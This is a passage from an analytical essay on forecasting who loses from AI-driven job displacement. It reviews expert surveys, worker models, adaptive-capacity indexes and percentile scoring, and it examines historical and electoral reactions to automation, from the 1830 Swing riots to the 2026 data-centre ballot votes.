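Finer categories would help only up to a point. The bureau counted 45% more musicians in 1995 than in 1984, although it had projected a rise of only 13%. That total included session drummers, who were losing work to drum machines in those years.

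## Forecasting how large the losses are and who bears them

Even if translators had a correct forecast that a fifth of their jobs will disappear, they would also need a forecast of people's incomes to estimate how much they stand to lose.

### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and experts received $100 an hour. Only about 2.5% of the 4,866 experts they invited are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for these differences.

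Respondents gave one set of forecasts based on everything they believed, and another set for each of three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and it surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers at their jobs. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

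The next table gives the economists' median forecasts. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Starting value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
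| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Unemployment rate | – | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected nothing without historical precedent. The richest tenth of Americans, for example, last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. Many respondents argued that businesses take decades to absorb a new technology, as they did with electricity. AI experts expected more change in the rapid scenario, with growth of 5.3% a year and unemployment of 8% by 2050. The survey showed historical data beside each question, which may have pulled answers towards past values.

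The economists were also very unsure. Their typical 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 45.5% to 61%. At the bottom of that range, tens of millions of people would leave the workforce.

Several of these questions concern distribution. Respondents also forecast youth unemployment, average life satisfaction and the shares of the labour force in office, service and manual work. But the paper's main text reports no results on how much a worker in a shrinking occupation would lose, how many existing workers would lose their jobs, or how long their losses would last.

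The survey's questions about occupations came closest to addressing who loses. Each respondent saw 10 of 43 occupational groups, ranked them by expected employment growth from 2025 to 2030 and marked those they expected to shrink. Economists were most optimistic about personal service workers, personal care workers, health professionals and the armed forces. They were most pessimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. The ranking hardly changed when respondents assumed rapid AI progress, and it had no visible relationship with exposure scores.

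Each of the 69 economists judged 10 groups, so about 16 economists on average judged any one group. The published results give the share who expected growth, so a group that nearly everyone expected to shrink by 1% would look worse than one that half expected to shrink by 60%. The groups are also broad. "Legal, social and cultural professionals" includes translators and musicians as well as lawyers and librarians.

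### Why the economists disagreed

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and much less about what a given level of capability would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the total variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
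| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists disagreed far more about the effects of a given level of AI than about which level to expect. However, most of the variance in their forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them.

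The method is somewhat biased towards this result because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts their difference as disagreement about economics. The effect on the 2030 growth figures is probably small. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of between 17% and 60%, and median growth was only 0.6 points lower in that scenario than in the moderate one. This difference in beliefs would therefore shift expected growth by about 0.26 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for the disagreement within scenarios. Two economists may also have imagined different machines when they read the same description of rapid progress, and that problem is harder to measure.

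Even with better forecasts of AI's abilities, economists would still disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI and whether displaced workers will find other jobs.

Karger and colleagues also asked which policies respondents supported.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, up to $25,000 a year for two years | 72% | 79% |
| Larger unemployment benefits with cover for wage losses | 62% | 64% |
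| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 48% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 31% | 55% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 14% | 57% |

A sixth proposal was a large federal programme of AI research. Economists preferred help aimed at displaced workers, while the public also supported broader measures. Most of the economists supported larger unemployment benefits, even though their median forecast was no effect on GDP growth or participation. They evidently supported the benefits for reasons that these two totals don't measure.

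### Models of individual workers

A structural model describes how workers choose jobs and how employers set pay. Researchers estimate the model's unknown quantities from data, and can then change the technology in the model and calculate what happens to workers with different skills. The result is a conditional forecast, meaning it predicts what will happen if a stated scenario comes true.

In Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, each occupation combines tasks in its own proportions, and each worker is better at some tasks than at others. Leaving aside random variation, the logarithm of worker $i$'s wage in occupation $o$ is

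$$w_{i,o} = \mu_o + \sum_{\tau} A_{o,\tau}\, s_{i,\tau},$$

where $s_{i,\tau}$ is the worker's skill at task $\tau$, $A_{o,\tau}$ is the share of working time the task takes, and $\mu_o$ covers everything that affects the whole occupation. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend the time on the others. Someone who was better at the automated task than at the rest loses, while a colleague with the opposite strengths gains.

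For example, suppose two translators each spend half their time drafting and half advising clients. The first has skills of 1.0 in drafting and 0.4 in advising, and the second has the reverse. Both start with an average skill of 0.7, the same wage and the same exposure score. If AI takes over all the drafting, the first translator's average falls to 0.4 and the second's rises to 1.0. With $\mu_o$ unchanged, the first loses 26% of their pay and the second gains 35%.

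To estimate the model, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 clusters and used a language model to write time diaries for each occupation. Because workers' skill at each task can't be observed directly, they inferred the spread of skills from a US survey that has followed the same people's jobs and wages since 1979, reasoning that people tend to choose work they are good at. They then assumed that language models automate the share of each cluster rated as fully automatable in exposure research.

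On average, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain and those in highly exposed ones lose. But the largest gains and losses both occur among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Many of the losers stay because their next-best occupations use the same skills, so pay there has fallen for them too. Analytical skills lose value, while social and skilled manual abilities gain value. Low earners do slightly better than high earners.

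Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, use the same survey of workers but allow people to learn on the job. They also account for AI simplifying tasks so that less skilled people can do them, in addition to automating tasks and making people faster. They had language models rate the skills that 19,530 tasks require, with and without AI, under the three scenarios from Karger and colleagues.

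In the moderate scenario, average wages eventually rise by 28%, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%. Nearly all the narrowing comes from simplification, and without it inequality would rise slightly. Administrative occupations shrink, while construction and manufacturing become more important. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls most, because newcomers can now do the work. Outcomes vary most among older workers, because only some of them happen to have skills that the new economy needs.

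These numbers depend heavily on who adopts AI. The 28% figure is for the case where everyone does. When Althoff and Reichardt include the costs of adoption, which are higher for less skilled workers, average wages rise by only 0.3%, although inequality still falls.

The two models also differ on which skills will gain value. Social skills gain value in Freund and Mann's model but lose value in Althoff and Reichardt's, where verbal skills fare worst. A translator who moved into client work because of Freund and Mann's model might regret it if Althoff and Reichardt's is right.

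Freund and Mann tested their model on the past by comparing US jobs before and after 2000. When they changed only the mix of tasks in each occupation, the model reproduced the rise in pay for social skills that other researchers had measured. This test is useful but easier than forecasting, because they used the change in tasks that had actually happened, which a forecaster in 1999 would have had to predict.

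Althoff and Reichardt's model matches the overall spread of wages before AI fairly well. Its predictions of which occupations people move to have a correlation of 0.56 with the data across 22 broad groups, but only 0.20 across finer groups, and the finer level is what matters to someone leaving a shrinking occupation. They also found that job advertisements since 2022 require less expertise in the occupations where they expected AI to simplify the work. This supports their account of how AI changes jobs but does not show what happens to the people in them.

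Even the finer groups are too broad to isolate the narrowest occupations. Both models use roughly the level of detail that puts translators in the same category as editors, reporters and public relations staff. Neither model includes unemployment. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, a displaced worker pays a one-off cost equal to about 29% of a year's wage and moves to another occupation. Long-serving employees in mass layoffs have lost far more than that, so the models probably understate the worst losses.

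### Who could cope with losing a job

Another approach leaves aside whether AI will eliminate a job and asks how well its workers would manage if it did. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations, which cover 96% of US workers. It has four parts:

- the median worker's savings and other easily sold assets, minus unsecured debts
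- how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones
- the density of employment in the places where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which counts against it.

Research on job loss supports each choice. In one US study that Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced workers aged 55–64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35–44. Manning and Aguirre put the four parts on a common scale, average them with equal weight and rank the occupations from 0 to 100.

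Most of the workers who are highly exposed are relatively well prepared to adapt. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, while 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the whole workforce, are in the bottom quarter for that capacity. These 6.1 million are spread fairly evenly across the country, with the highest shares in college towns and state capitals, where universities and governments employ many clerks.

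All 6.1 million work in ten occupations, and more than four-fifths of them are general office clerks, secretaries or medical secretaries. Interpreters and translators have an exposure of 82%, higher than any of the ten, but they rank 29th out of 100 for capacity and so fall just outside the group. Raising the cutoff from 25 to 30 would include them, along with receptionists, tax preparers and insurance clerks, and increase the total to about 7.4 million. The count of 53,000 translators leaves out the self-employed.

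Workers in high-ranked occupations can still have large losses. Savings help people pay the rent while they search for work, but Manning and Aguirre found little evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs. Studies disagree about whether education reduces losses. In one, displaced graduates lost 20% of their wages and people who had not finished high school lost 3%, while another found smaller losses among the better educated. The index describes an occupation's typical worker, so it can't identify an illustrator with no savings in a generally prosperous profession.

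Displacement also depends on how much control workers have over their jobs. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of such measures, argues that scores that ignore what workers want will overpredict displacement where workers decide how to do their work. Many freelance translators did not have that control when agencies switched to post-editing.

### The 11 million figure

In late September 2026, several news outlets reported that about 11 million Americans might have to change jobs. The number comes from *Workforce in motion*, a report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey. Gonzalez (2026), in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*, attributed the job changes to AI, but McKinsey's estimate also includes the effects of other kinds of automation and long-term trends such as an ageing population.

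In McKinsey's main estimate, automation reduces demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs by 2035, while growth creates demand for more than 40 million. A forecast of net employment would show a gain of at least 4 million. Much of the change happens within occupations, but 11 million people, about 7% of employees, would have to move to a different one. That figure could range from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast automation spreads.

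Ramírez and colleagues also estimate that only one in seven of these workers could enter a growing occupation with little retraining and no loss of pay. Almost half would face large skill gaps, lower wages or qualifications that take a long time to earn. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential. Most of the new work in health care and construction cannot be done remotely, as Gioino (2026) notes in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, so some workers would also have to move house.

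These figures come from a consultancy's model. They estimate how many people would need to move but don't measure how much each would lose. They are also easy to confuse with two similar numbers.

| Number | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 million | Manning and Aguirre | Workers in highly exposed occupations with low capacity to adapt, whether or not AI displaces them |
| 11 million | Ramírez and colleagues | Workers who may need a new occupation by 2035 |
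| About 10 million | Karger and colleagues | How many fewer people would be in the labour force in 2050 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress |

The last number comes from the economists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, which were 55% with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow progress. Among 270 million adults, that 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down. Those people would have left the labour force, while McKinsey's 11 million would mostly be looking for other work.

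### Simulated workers and adjusted growth

Simulations can follow each worker year by year, including those who stop working. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 Chinese workers, using a language model to decide whether each one learns new skills, changes occupation, stays put or leaves the labour market. Inequality rises steadily in the simulation, and subsidies for training low earners reduce the rise.

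Hu and colleagues set many of the consequences by hand. Workers in highly exposed occupations who stay in them take a 25% pay cut, and those who successfully learn new skills get a 21% rise. The simulation has no employers whose demand for labour could grow, so cheaper production can't create jobs. The rise in inequality follows largely from these rules. The researchers repeated the simulation 30 times and tried other language models, which shows that the result does not depend on chance or on the choice of language model. They also compared the workers' starting wages and occupations with official data, but this doesn't test what happens to the workers afterwards.

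Other researchers adjust growth figures for inequality, though the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, barely changes when a small group loses heavily. Kandasamy's version also removes inflation twice, because it divides GDP per head that is already adjusted for inflation by consumer prices. If all prices and incomes rose by 20% and nothing else changed, the index would fall by 17%.

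Kandasamy defends dividing by consumer prices because they can rise faster than the prices of what a country produces. That is true, but correcting for it would require only the ratio between the two price indexes. The error is large enough to affect the main finding, that adjusted prosperity has fallen well behind GDP in every G7 country. The rise in the US Gini coefficient from 40.0 to 41.8 lowers the index by 3%, while dividing by consumer prices lowers it by about 20% for 2019 to early 2026 alone.

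A correctly calculated index would still miss many individual losses, because measures of this kind don't record who is where in the distribution. Suppose an illustrator's income falls from 60 to 30 while a web designer's rises from 30 to 60. The average, the Gini coefficient and every percentile of income stay the same. The richest tenth's share of wealth and the wage ratios in the models have the same limitation. Researchers can detect the illustrator's loss only by comparing each person's income with that person's earlier income.

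### What a forecast of losses would report

The next table shows an invented five-year forecast for an occupation with 50,000 workers. The earnings figures compare these workers, including those who leave the occupation, with similar people in other occupations.

| Quantity | Central forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Existing jobs that disappear | 15,000 | 8,000 to 24,000 |
| New jobs in the occupation | 9,000 | 4,000 to 13,000 |
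| Earnings change, 10th percentile | −55% | −75% to −30% |
| Earnings change, median | −6% | −15% to 0% |
| Earnings change, 90th percentile | +15% | +5% to +25% |
| Share of workers who lose more than half their earnings | 12% | 4% to 22% |
| Typical time before a displaced worker's earnings recover | 3 years | 1 to more than 5 years |

The net loss is 6,000 jobs, but two and a half times that many disappear. The table's percentile rows show differences between workers, a tenth of whom lose more than 55%, while the last column shows the forecaster's uncertainty about each figure. The ranges in Karger and colleagues' survey all show this kind of uncertainty, so a 10th percentile there is a pessimistic forecast for the whole country and does not describe the worst-off tenth of workers.

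The forecast should also cover places, since losing a job does more harm where there are few other jobs. But it can't divide the country very finely for a small occupation. Manning and Aguirre's map has 927 urban areas, which would contain an average of 57 employed translators each. A forecaster would do better to group areas into strong and weak job markets.

### Scoring a percentile forecast

Forecasters can score percentiles once they know what happened to the workers. The usual method is the pinball loss. If $f$ is the forecast for percentile $q$ (written as a fraction) and $y$ is a worker's actual change in earnings, the score is

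$$L_q(f, y) = \begin{cases} q\,(y - f) & \text{if } y \ge f \\ (1-q)\,(f - y) & \text{if } y < f \end{cases}$$

and a lower score is better. Suppose the forecast for the 10th percentile is −45%. A worker who loses 60% is 15 points below it, which adds 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. A worker whose earnings don't change is 45 points above it and adds only 0.1 × 45 = 4.5. Outcomes below the 10th percentile are supposed to be rare, so the rule penalises them nine times as heavily per point. The two penalties balance when a tenth of workers fall below the forecast, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the percentile they really believe.

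Suppose ten workers' earnings change by −60, −30, −10, −5, 0, 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 percent, an average of −8 percent. Two forecasters predicted that average, but the first expected the loss to be evenly spread and the second expected a few workers to lose a lot.

| Percentile | Even losses: forecast | Average score | Concentrated losses: forecast | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −12% | 7.0 | −45% | 5.2 |
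| 50th | −8% | 7.6 | 0% | 6.5 |
| 90th | −4% | 5.3 | +10% | 1.8 |
| Mean of the three | | 6.6 | | 4.5 |

The forecasts score equally well on the average alone, but the second is better, and the pinball loss correctly reflects this. The 10th percentile does not show how far below it the worst-off fall, so the forecast should also give the chance of a very large loss.

The same rule can score a forecaster's uncertainty about a number. The economists' typical 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for annual GDP growth to 2030 were 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0%. If growth turns out to be 3.5%, the scores will be 0.25, 0.50 and 0.05. One result is weak evidence of skill, so a fair comparison needs many forecasts. Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its scenario comes true. The survey also collected 10th and 90th percentiles only for the overall and rapid cases.

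### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it captures about losses | Data it needs | Test against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey (Karger and colleagues) | National totals, and which broad occupations may shrink | Experts' time | First results due around 2030 |
| Worker model (Freund and Mann) | Wage gains and losses within occupations, without unemployment | Tasks, wages and job histories | Reproduces rising pay for social skills after 2000 |
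| Worker model (Althoff and Reichardt) | The same, with learning and costs of changing occupation | The same, plus test scores | Fits wages before AI; weak on moves between narrow occupations |
| Adaptive capacity (Manning and Aguirre) | Who would struggle after losing a job | Savings, age, skills and location | Earlier job-loss studies support its parts; it does not forecast displacement |
| Job pathways (Ramírez and colleagues) | How many people must change occupation, and how hard that is | Skills, wages, credentials and projected demand | A model estimate for 2035 |
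| Simulation (Hu and colleagues) | Each imaginary worker's path, including exits | Starting wages and assumed rules | Only the starting values |
| Inequality-adjusted GDP (Kandasamy) | Changes in the overall distribution | Published national statistics | Mainly describes the past |

The worker models come closest to forecasting individual losses, and adding unemployment would improve them more than refining their exposure scores. The expert survey's forecasts are the easiest to check against later outcomes, but its questions would have to change. Adaptive capacity is useful for deciding where to offer help before anyone knows which jobs will be lost.

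Forecasters can test whether such forecasts work without waiting until 2035. Using the Swedish records that Edin and colleagues used, they could give a model only the data available in 1985, predict the percentiles of typists' later earnings and calculate the pinball loss. But because what happened to typists is already known, they could adjust the model until it fits. It would be safer to build the model on some declining occupations and score it on others that its builders had not looked at.

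## Whether economic losers turn against a technology

If the people who lose from AI were likely to turn against it, politicians would have their own reason to want a forecast of who will lose. The argument that the losers will turn against it has four premises: the losses fall on a group of people who can tell that they have lost; these people blame the technology; they act on that belief by voting, striking or rioting; and enough others join them to change what governments or companies do. Each premise matters only if the ones before it hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 24%.

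### Threshing machines in 1830

In early nineteenth-century England, farm labourers earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain with a flail to loosen it from the husks. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. The machines spread faster after 1810. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest grew to more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. People called them the Swing riots, after a mythical leader, Captain Swing.

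Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes and found that riots occurred in 13.6% of those with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one. They located the machines using farming surveys from the period and advertisements found by searching 118,758 issues of regional newspapers.

A simple comparison of parishes could understate how much machines increased rioting, because farmers who expected trouble might not have bought one. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable, since early machines were profitable only for wheat and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, but they had not been calmer before then. With this method, the estimate is that each extra recorded machine caused about 6.5 riots, more than 16 times the estimate from the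 simple comparison.

The newspapers missed many machines, which explains why that figure looks implausibly high. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If that rate was typical, there were about nine machines for each one advertised, and the effect of each machine was closer to 0.7 riots, still more than twice the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

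The riots had other causes besides machines, including a poor harvest, news of revolutions in France and Belgium, and the enclosure of common land, which had left many labourers with nowhere to keep a cow. The link between machines and riots was stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. It was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those farther away. These comparisons are less rigorous than the soil test, but they fit the evidence that displaced workers lose less when other jobs are nearby.

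The first three premises held for the labourers of 1830. They were the largest group of workers in most English counties, they lost much of their winter income quickly, and they could see the machine that had taken it. Most of them had no vote, so they rioted. The fourth premise held only in part. Local craftsmen joined in, but the army suppressed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Few later technologies have hit so large a group so suddenly. American telephone operators lost their work more suddenly, but there were far fewer of them.

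### Robots, imports and elections

Modern workers can vote, so researchers have looked for their reaction in election results. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 US presidential election. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry added nationally between 2011 and 2015. They compared that exposure with the change in the Republican vote share between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

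Each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a 2.0-point larger rise in the Republican share. The figure fell to 0.5 points after controlling for unemployment, education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states. Using each area's industries in 1980 as an instrumental variable raised the estimate to 1.3 points. A second instrument, based on robots in ten European countries, was too weak to be informative with all the controls included.

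Frey and colleagues used the 1.3 estimate to calculate what would have happened if robot exposure had hardly grown before the election. The last column of the next table shows the same calculation with the 0.5 estimate.

| State | Actual Republican lead | With 95% less growth in exposure, 1.3 estimate | The same, 0.5 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.34 |
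| Michigan | 0.22 | −3.75 | −1.43 |

With the higher estimate, Hillary Clinton would have won all three states and the presidency. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and without it she would have lost the Electoral College. With the lower estimate, she would have won only Michigan of the three. The 2016 result is a poor measure of any influence, because Trump won these states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, and many factors could have shifted that many votes.

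Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, cite their own calculation that Clinton would have won three more states in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Their main results concern Congress. Between 2002 and 2010, an area at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports became about 15 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican than an area at the 25th percentile. Moderate Democrats lost the most. Conservative Republicans gained in counties with a white majority and liberal Democrats gained in counties without one, so similar economic losses pushed voters in opposite directions.

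The effect on presidential elections was smaller. The same difference in exposure raised the Republican vote share by about one percentage point between 2000 and 2016, a result just short of conventional statistical significance. Autor and colleagues also acknowledge a study of the 1992 to 2008 elections, which found that exposure to Chinese trade seemed to hurt Republican presidential candidates.

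*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) found a shift towards the radical right in 14 European countries. When a region's exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, the radical right's share of the vote, which averaged 5.7%, rose by 1.8 percentage points.

Anelli and colleagues also studied survey answers from about 100,000 people. Robots may already have pushed some people into other work, so a person's present job can be a misleading measure of exposure. The researchers therefore predicted the job that someone of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have had before the robots came. A man who would once have worked in a car plant and now serves fast food counts as exposed, even if no robot ever replaced him. People who would have become translators if machine translation had not slowed hiring have suffered a similar loss. An increase of one standard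 deviation in this personal exposure raised the chance of voting for the radical right by 1.3 or 2.8 percentage points, depending on which exposure scores were used.

Age, sex and education may influence how people vote for reasons other than exposure to robots. When the researchers controlled for occupational class and for values, including attitudes to tradition and gay rights, the effect of exposure shrank but did not disappear. In a later version covering 13 countries, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), exposure also raised support for the radical left, though by less.

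This is good evidence that automation changes votes, but much weaker evidence that voters turn against automation, because none of these elections was about robots.

### Who gets the blame

Trump campaigned on jobs, trade and immigration. European radical-right parties make what Anelli and colleagues call a very generic promise of protection. It can include a tax on companies that adopt robots, but it puts far more weight on borders and national tradition. Workers who lose out to machines could instead vote for parties that promise to share the gains. Anelli and colleagues cite two studies in which people in automatable jobs wanted the government to do more about inequality, yet the mainstream left did not gain their votes.

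One reason is that workers often can't tell what caused their losses. A factory that hires fewer people may have bought robots, lost customers to a Chinese rival, or done both. In research that Anelli and colleagues cite, people preferred to respond to job losses by limiting trade, even when technology had caused the losses. In another experiment they cite, participants decided whom a company should lay off. They chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

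Firms that buy robots are also harder to resent than foreign competitors, and a town may not want to punish its most successful employer. Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition had led to the decline of whole industrial districts, while the firms adopting robots were dynamic and successful.

People do express concern about technology's effect on jobs when asked directly. Frey and colleagues report a 2014 poll of 1,002 Americans aged 25 to 54 who had no job. Among those able to work, who could give several reasons for being out of work, 35% cited technology, 32% cited jobs going overseas and 66% cited a lack of good jobs. In a 2017 survey, 58% of American adults wanted a limit on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. Such views have little effect on an election if the candidates campaign on other issues.

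Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less likely to believe they could influence politics. Some may therefore vote against whoever is in power, and others may not act at all.

Unions used to connect this kind of grievance to specific demands. Stanig told PsyPost that their decline was probably part of the reason the reaction was right-wing. Automation may have contributed to that decline. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) found that in 15 western European countries, union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots because the mix of jobs changed.

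AI may be easier to blame than a factory robot. A translator whose agency switches to having people edit machine translations knows why their pay rate has halved, and an illustrator can see the AI-generated picture a client used instead of their work. Employers also name AI when they announce job cuts, whether or not it is the main reason.

### Small occupations and their power

The United States had 73,900 interpreters and translators in 2025, or about 170 per congressional district, and the average district has roughly 620,000 adults. Even if they all voted the same way, interpreters and translators could decide only an extremely close election.

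A larger group would be harder to ignore. Manning and Aguirre's 6.1 million workers with high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt come to about 14,000 per congressional district, or just over 2% of adults. Most are clerks and secretaries, who work in small numbers for thousands of different employers. Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had such strong political effects because its losses were concentrated in particular places and among less-educated men. The Straits Times article *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) attributes Washington's slow response partly to how scattered AI's job losses are.

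An occupation with few votes can still have power if it can stop something others need. American musicians and newspaper printers won their best terms that way. According to Garekar, several unions are trying to do the same with AI. Members of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, won an arbitration case that forced the owner of Politico to shut down two error-prone AI tools in May 2026. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, demands that hospitals get union approval for any technology that affects patient care. The largest American union federation wants guarantees against layoffs and pay cuts caused by AI.

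These unions mostly protect people who still have an employer. Freelance translators and illustrators, who have suffered some of the clearest losses so far, can't shut down a newspaper or a hospital by striking. Some of them have an audience, and the British organisations for authors and illustrators have used their members' accounts of their losses to campaign for rules on AI. A novelist or singer can probably get a minister's attention more easily than a typist with the same loss, so public sympathy doesn't reliably show who has lost most.

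Politicians have so far shown little interest in the losers. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Fewer than 1% were about AI and work, even in 2026. Of the policies speakers proposed for AI and work, 55.2% were for investment and wider adoption, 21.8% for regulation and restriction, 20.6% for training and only 2.3% for compensation.

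Radical-right parties gained votes from industrial automation, but they mostly spoke of AI as an opportunity, as mainstream conservatives did. The strongest calls for restriction came from the radical left. This could change quickly if a party thought that opposing AI would win votes. Opposition parties already talk about threats from AI more than governing parties do, even after adjusting for ideology.

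### What people expect AI to do to work

Garekar reports that in a February 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. 19% expected a positive effect on the economy, while 57% were optimistic about medical research. Nearly two-thirds, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

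Opinions this widespread can't come only from people whose jobs AI has taken. To find out whether personal exposure matters, researchers have to compare people within the same survey. Chueri and Törnberg summarise several studies in which views on slowing or regulating technology depended on what people thought they and society would gain from it. Earlier research found that workers at risk from automation tended to favour compensation but did not necessarily support spending on skills.

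For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, which develops AI, supported the survey and is one of Jacobs's two affiliations. Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most in their jobs. About a quarter worked mainly for the money, while the rest cared more about purpose, company or status. Those who worked mainly for money were the most negative about AI's political effects overall and the keenest to dismantle existing institutions.

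By contrast, when people expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, political pessimism and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose most steeply among workers who valued their jobs for reasons other than pay. This may help explain why people with generous benefits can still turn to anti-establishment parties, since benefits do not replace the company of colleagues or pride in a skill.

But Jacobs measured expectations and politics at the same time, and people who already think the system is rigged may be more likely to expect harm from AI. A randomised experiment could test whether expectations change policy views by giving half the respondents a forecast of AI's effect on their own occupation and then asking everyone about policy. Even that would measure only what people say in a survey, not how they vote or whether they strike.

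### The data-centre votes of 2026

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the data centres that run AI went against development, according to a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count reported in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). The main complaints were about electricity, water and the cost of living. Garekar writes that utility bills had risen by up to 267% over five years in some areas. Nearby residents also objected to the noise.

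The theory that displaced workers drive the backlash does not easily explain the votes, because the backlash came before most of the displacement. Economists at Goldman Sachs wrote after the election that a wave of layoffs caused by AI had not yet arrived. By the end of October, employers had cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts, about a fifth of the year's total. That is about one cut for every 1,300 of the country's roughly 160 million workers. Only 1,265 of the cuts were announced in October.

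These numbers both overcount and undercount the jobs lost to AI. Kate Fortmueller, who studies labour in film and television, told Newsweek that chief executives use AI as "a convenient boogey-man" for cuts they want to make anyway. The count also leaves out reduced hiring and freelancers' lost commissions. Even if the true loss were ten times as large, displaced workers would be fewer than 1% of the workforce, far too few to win 40 local votes without a lot of help.

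The people who live near a data centre fit the four premises much better. They know who they are, and they can see the building and read their electricity bills. A local ballot measure lets them vote on that building alone, in a place where they may be a large share of the electorate. Others join easily because higher bills also affect people who have never thought about AI. Data centres employ few workers, so few people nearby have a job there to defend. The votes support the general idea that concentrated losses produce opposition, but the losers were mostly households rather than workers.

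The result is weaker evidence of national opinion than the score implies, because measures reach the ballot where a dispute already exists, so the 41 places were not a random sample. A voter who rejects a local data centre may still be happy to use AI that runs elsewhere. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, wrote that building AI infrastructure had been "on the ballot this year, and it lost", but that earlier attempts to slow it had been temporary or had made little progress.

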